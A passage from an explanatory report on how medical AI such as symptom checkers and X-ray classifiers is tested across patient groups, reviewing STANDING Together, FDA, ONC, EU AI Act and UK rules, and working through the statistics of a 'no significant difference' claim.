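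| Scores, 65 or over | 160 of 200 right: 80%, interval 74% to 86%. Under-triage in 9 of 60 urgent cases: 15%, interval 6% to 24% |
| Missing groups | Nobody who writes in Spanish, and nobody who gave up before sending a message |
| Authors and graders | Six nurses and 40 patients wrote the cases; two physicians graded the answers without knowing the patient's group |

The report should print counts next to percentages so that readers can recalculate the intervals and check that the group scores add up to the overall score. The second check reveals the implausible Nigerian figure in AfriMed-QA. The report should also list every group comparison the evaluator ran, including those that found no significant gap, since one significant gap means less if it came from 20 comparisons. The query profile that Rajkomar and colleagues propose would fill in part of this table automatically, but not the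 rows on scores, authors and graders.

### STANDING Together

STANDING Together, an international project on diversity in health data, has produced the most widely agreed list of this kind. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, sets out its 29 recommendations. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. According to EASE's 2025 summary for journal editors, which has the same title, 194 of the contributors voted on 32 draft items over three online rounds and a meeting.

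The first 18 recommendations are for people who make datasets. They should explain in plain language where the data came from, why they were collected, which groups are present, how each attribute was recorded, what is missing, and any known errors or biases. The other 11 are for people who use a dataset to build or test a system. They should decide in advance which groups could be at risk, compare the data with the intended patients, report performance for those groups, and say what they will do about any gap or uncertainty.

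The Boston chest X-rays are an example of how the two parts work together. The dataset's creators would state that ethnicity and insurance are recorded only for patients who had been in intensive care. A researcher testing a classifier on the X-rays would then have to explain how that affects a comparison between Black and white patients.

The recommendations from Alderman and colleagues are voluntary and set no minimum number of cases. A developer with only 20 older patients could follow all of them by reporting the shortage. Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist, and want readers to treat a failure to report a dataset's limits as a limitation. They wrote the recommendations with patient datasets in mind, so anyone testing a chatbot also needs to report who wrote the vignettes and who graded the answers.

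### The FDA's guidance on AI devices

The FDA's main document on testing medical AI is a draft guidance from January 6, 2025, described in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025). The agency recommends that developers use test data that represent the intended patients and report results for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity or disease severity, and for different hospitals and equipment.

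The guidance was still a draft in early 2026. The final version was then on the FDA's B-list of planned documents, which the agency will publish if resources permit. Neither draft nor final guidance creates a legal duty, and a company can take another route if it persuades the FDA that its device is safe and effective. Some commentary reads as though the matter were settled. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, for example, describes developers as "increasingly expected" to validate performance across representative populations, which may be a fair account of what FDA reviewers ask for.

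The draft also concerns what a company submits to the FDA, but a hospital sees only the public summary. The low disclosure rates in those summaries predate the draft. For example, 15.5% of the summaries for devices authorized in 2024 disclosed race or ethnicity.

### US rules on decision-support software

Another set of federal rules covers predictive tools inside electronic health records, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Since January 2025, certified software that offers such a tool has had to show users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include the tool's intended population, the data it was trained on and how well it performs. Several concern fairness directly, including how well the patients in the data represent the population and how fair the tool was in testing.

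This was a disclosure rule and did not require a representative test. A developer who had not tested a tool on outside data could mark those fields as unavailable, though a hospital could at least see that the information was missing and ask about it.

The requirement is about to end. On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, finalized a rule called HTI-5 that removes both the 31 items and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress on it, *Department of Health and Human Services*. As of early December, the requirement still applies for about three more weeks.

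ONC first proposed to remove 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14. So ONC dropped many of its proposals but kept this one, although most public comments opposed it. The California Attorney General (2026) had compared the 31 items to a nutrition label.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the label during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Clinicians probably did rarely open the label, but that isn't a strong reason to remove it. As Nonalgorithmic argues, its main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, and they can now get the information only by requiring it in a contract. The last argument is weaker still, because many of these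 tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

The nondiscrimination rule issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find decision-support tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. It doesn't require anyone to test a tool on representative patients or publish subgroup results. A program whose only input is an image doesn't measure any of these traits, so a hospital could leave it out of this search even if it works much worse on dark skin.

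A related protection has also narrowed. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which the health department will no longer use disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another even though nobody intended it. Most of the accuracy gaps described so far are unintended in this way, so a table of subgroup scores now carries less legal weight in a Title VI complaint.

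### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules that makes representative test data a legal duty for medical AI. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in any medical device that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting of use. Developers must check the data for biases and gaps.

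Article 10 doesn't set a number of patients that counts as "sufficiently", and it doesn't require developers to publish subgroup scores. Article 13 comes closer to requiring those scores, because the instructions for a high-risk system must give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", though that phrase is open to interpretation.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the date for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, a year later than the original Act required. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the Act's list of stand-alone systems, which includes emergency patient triage. A hospital's triage software may therefore have to comply eight months before its X-ray classifier.

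The same amendment should make it easier to test each patient group separately. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, and evaluators can't compare groups without recording which group each patient belongs to. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing data to detect bias.

### The UK

The UK has no equivalent of Article 10. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI as a device, mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The regulations require a manufacturer to show that a device is safe and performs as intended, but set no specific rule for the mix of patients in an AI test.

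In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten guiding principles that give more specific advice. The agencies recommend datasets that represent the intended patients, testing that accounts for important subgroups, and clear information for users about performance in those subgroups. The principles are not binding. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care, so this position may change.

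Public bodies have a separate duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and so on. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sex bias. The maker had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. NHS hospitals have the same duty, so they have good reason to ask for subgroup results before buying an AI tool.

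| Rule | Representative test data | Subgroup results | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommended | Recommended, in the submission | Draft at the last published update; not binding |
| US certification rule for decision support | Not required | Disclosure only | Ends December 28, 2026 |
| US nondiscrimination rule (Section 1557) | Not required | Not required | In force |
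| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 13 | Required | In the instructions, "when appropriate" | Applies to medical devices from August 2, 2028 |
| UK guiding principles | Recommended | Recommended, for users | Not binding |

The device rules may not apply to a chatbot if its maker presents it as a source of general health information rather than a diagnostic tool. Many of the systems that patients consult directly are presented this way.

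### Pulse oximeters, where the FDA named a number

Regulators can be more exact when they write for a single product. A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In people with darker skin, it can miss dangerously low oxygen. In January 2025, the FDA proposed new testing recommendations in FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, and Medical Brief compares them with the earlier ones:

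| | Earlier recommendation | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 150 |
| Share with dark skin | 15% | 25% |
| Share of readings from people with dark skin | Not specified | At least 30% |

That would raise the number of dark-skinned participants from about two to at least 38. Under the proposal, researchers would record skin tone using both the ten-shade Monk scale and an instrument that measures skin color, so that the result doesn't depend only on visual judgment. They would then spread the participants across three skin-tone groups.

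The separate targets for people and readings are sensible because multiple readings from one volunteer are no more independent than 16 versions of one vignette. If the rule counted only readings, a maker could meet it by testing the same two dark-skinned volunteers repeatedly.

The proposal also rightly puts the burden of proof on the maker. If the maker has demonstrated comparable accuracy across skin tones, the FDA recommends saying so prominently on the label. A small study that found no significant difference shouldn't be enough to justify that statement.

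Researchers testing a symptom checker can't simply adopt the figure of 150. Comparing an oximeter reading with a blood sample shows how far off the device was, whereas a symptom checker's answer is usually scored right or wrong, which gives less information. With 38 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error would be 9.5 percentage points. Researchers can still use the same form of rule, with a minimum for each group, a stated way of measuring the attribute, and separate counts of people and readings.

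The proposal is marked "Draft – Not for Implementation", and like the AI guidance, it would not be binding even if finalized. The FDA's 2013 recommendation is a discouraging precedent, because Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the clearance summaries since then mention testing on diverse skin tones. Some makers may have run the tests and left them out of the summary, but a buyer can't tell which ones.

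### Judging a claim of no difference

Suppose a company tests its symptom checker on 2,000 messages. The checker is right on 1,767 of the 1,900 written in fluent English (93%) and on 88 of the 100 written in less fluent English (88%). The company advertises 93% accuracy and "no significant difference by fluency".

Both statements are accurate. The overall score is 92.8%, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1.5 to 11.5 points, which includes zero. But the test hasn't shown that the checker works equally well for both groups. It may be wrong 12 times in 100 for less fluent patients and 7 times in 100 for other patients, and the gap could be more than twice as large as those 5 points. If the true gap is 5 points, a test of this size would find it significant only about a third of the time.

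A reviewer should ask how large an accuracy gap the company would have accepted between fluent and less fluent users, and whether it chose that limit before seeing the results. If the limit is 5 percentage points, the results don't settle whether the gap is within it. Assuming the checker is 93% accurate for both groups, the company would need about 320 less fluent cases alongside its 1,900 fluent ones to have an 80% chance of showing that it is. That is 220 more than it has, a modest request for a company selling a medical product.

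The 100 less fluent cases may also not be independent. If they are 20 vignettes, each written in five kinds of weak English, they could provide only as much information as 20 independent cases, and the interval would widen to about −9 to 19 points.

The reviewer should next check where the messages came from by asking to read 20 of them, because fluent vignettes with typos inserted would not test what happens when patients leave symptoms out. If all 20 mention when the pain started, where it spreads and what the patient takes for it, they are unlikely to come from people who find English hard. If the messages are real, the reviewer should also ask how the company obtained them, because a usage log omits anyone who gave up, and routine cleaning removes the shortest messages.

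The two groups may also have different illnesses. If the less fluent messages are mostly about colds and rashes while the fluent ones include strokes and ectopic pregnancies, the checker did worse on the easier cases. If the less fluent messages describe the harder cases, the illnesses may explain the gap. A clinician could test this cheaply by writing a fluent version of each of the 100 messages with the same facts and running the checker on both versions, though this won't measure the effect of missing facts.

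The kind of mistake matters more than any of the totals. Suppose a quarter of the messages in each group are urgent, and the checker's errors are distributed like this:

| | Fluent | Less fluent |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,900 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 133 (7%) | 12 (12%) |
| Urgent messages | 475 | 25 |
| Urgent messages under-triaged | 38 (8%) | 6 (24%) |

These figures are consistent with everything the company has published. Under-triage is three times as common among the less fluent patients, but the interval for that gap is about −1 to 33 points. Because the interval includes zero, the company could again report no significant difference. A rate based on 25 cases is unreliable and doesn't justify launching the product.

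The reviewer also needs to know who wrote the reference answers and who graded the checker's output. If a patient writes only "I have pain in chest", the checker should ask about other symptoms or send the patient to emergency care. If the reference answer was based on the full vignette, the grader may have penalized the checker for asking a sensible question. If a language model did the grading, a physician should regrade a sample from both groups, because an automated grader that scores one group more leniently could hide a real accuracy gap or create a false one.

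Finally, the test has to match the product. The company may have tested an earlier model or a different prompt, or scored single answers when real patients hold a conversation. All 2,000 messages were in English, so the test didn't measure accuracy for patients who write in Spanish. The company may also have compared fluency, age, sex and insurance but reported only the favorable results.

If the company can't answer these questions, the reviewer can rewrite the claim to match the evidence: "The checker was right in 93% of fluent messages and 88% of less fluent ones. The test was too small to rule out a gap of up to 11.5 points." A clinic where few patients have trouble with English might accept that evidence for questions about vaccines and opening hours. For chest pain, it should wait for the larger test and, until then, give patients who struggle with English a quick way to reach a nurse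 and an interpreter.
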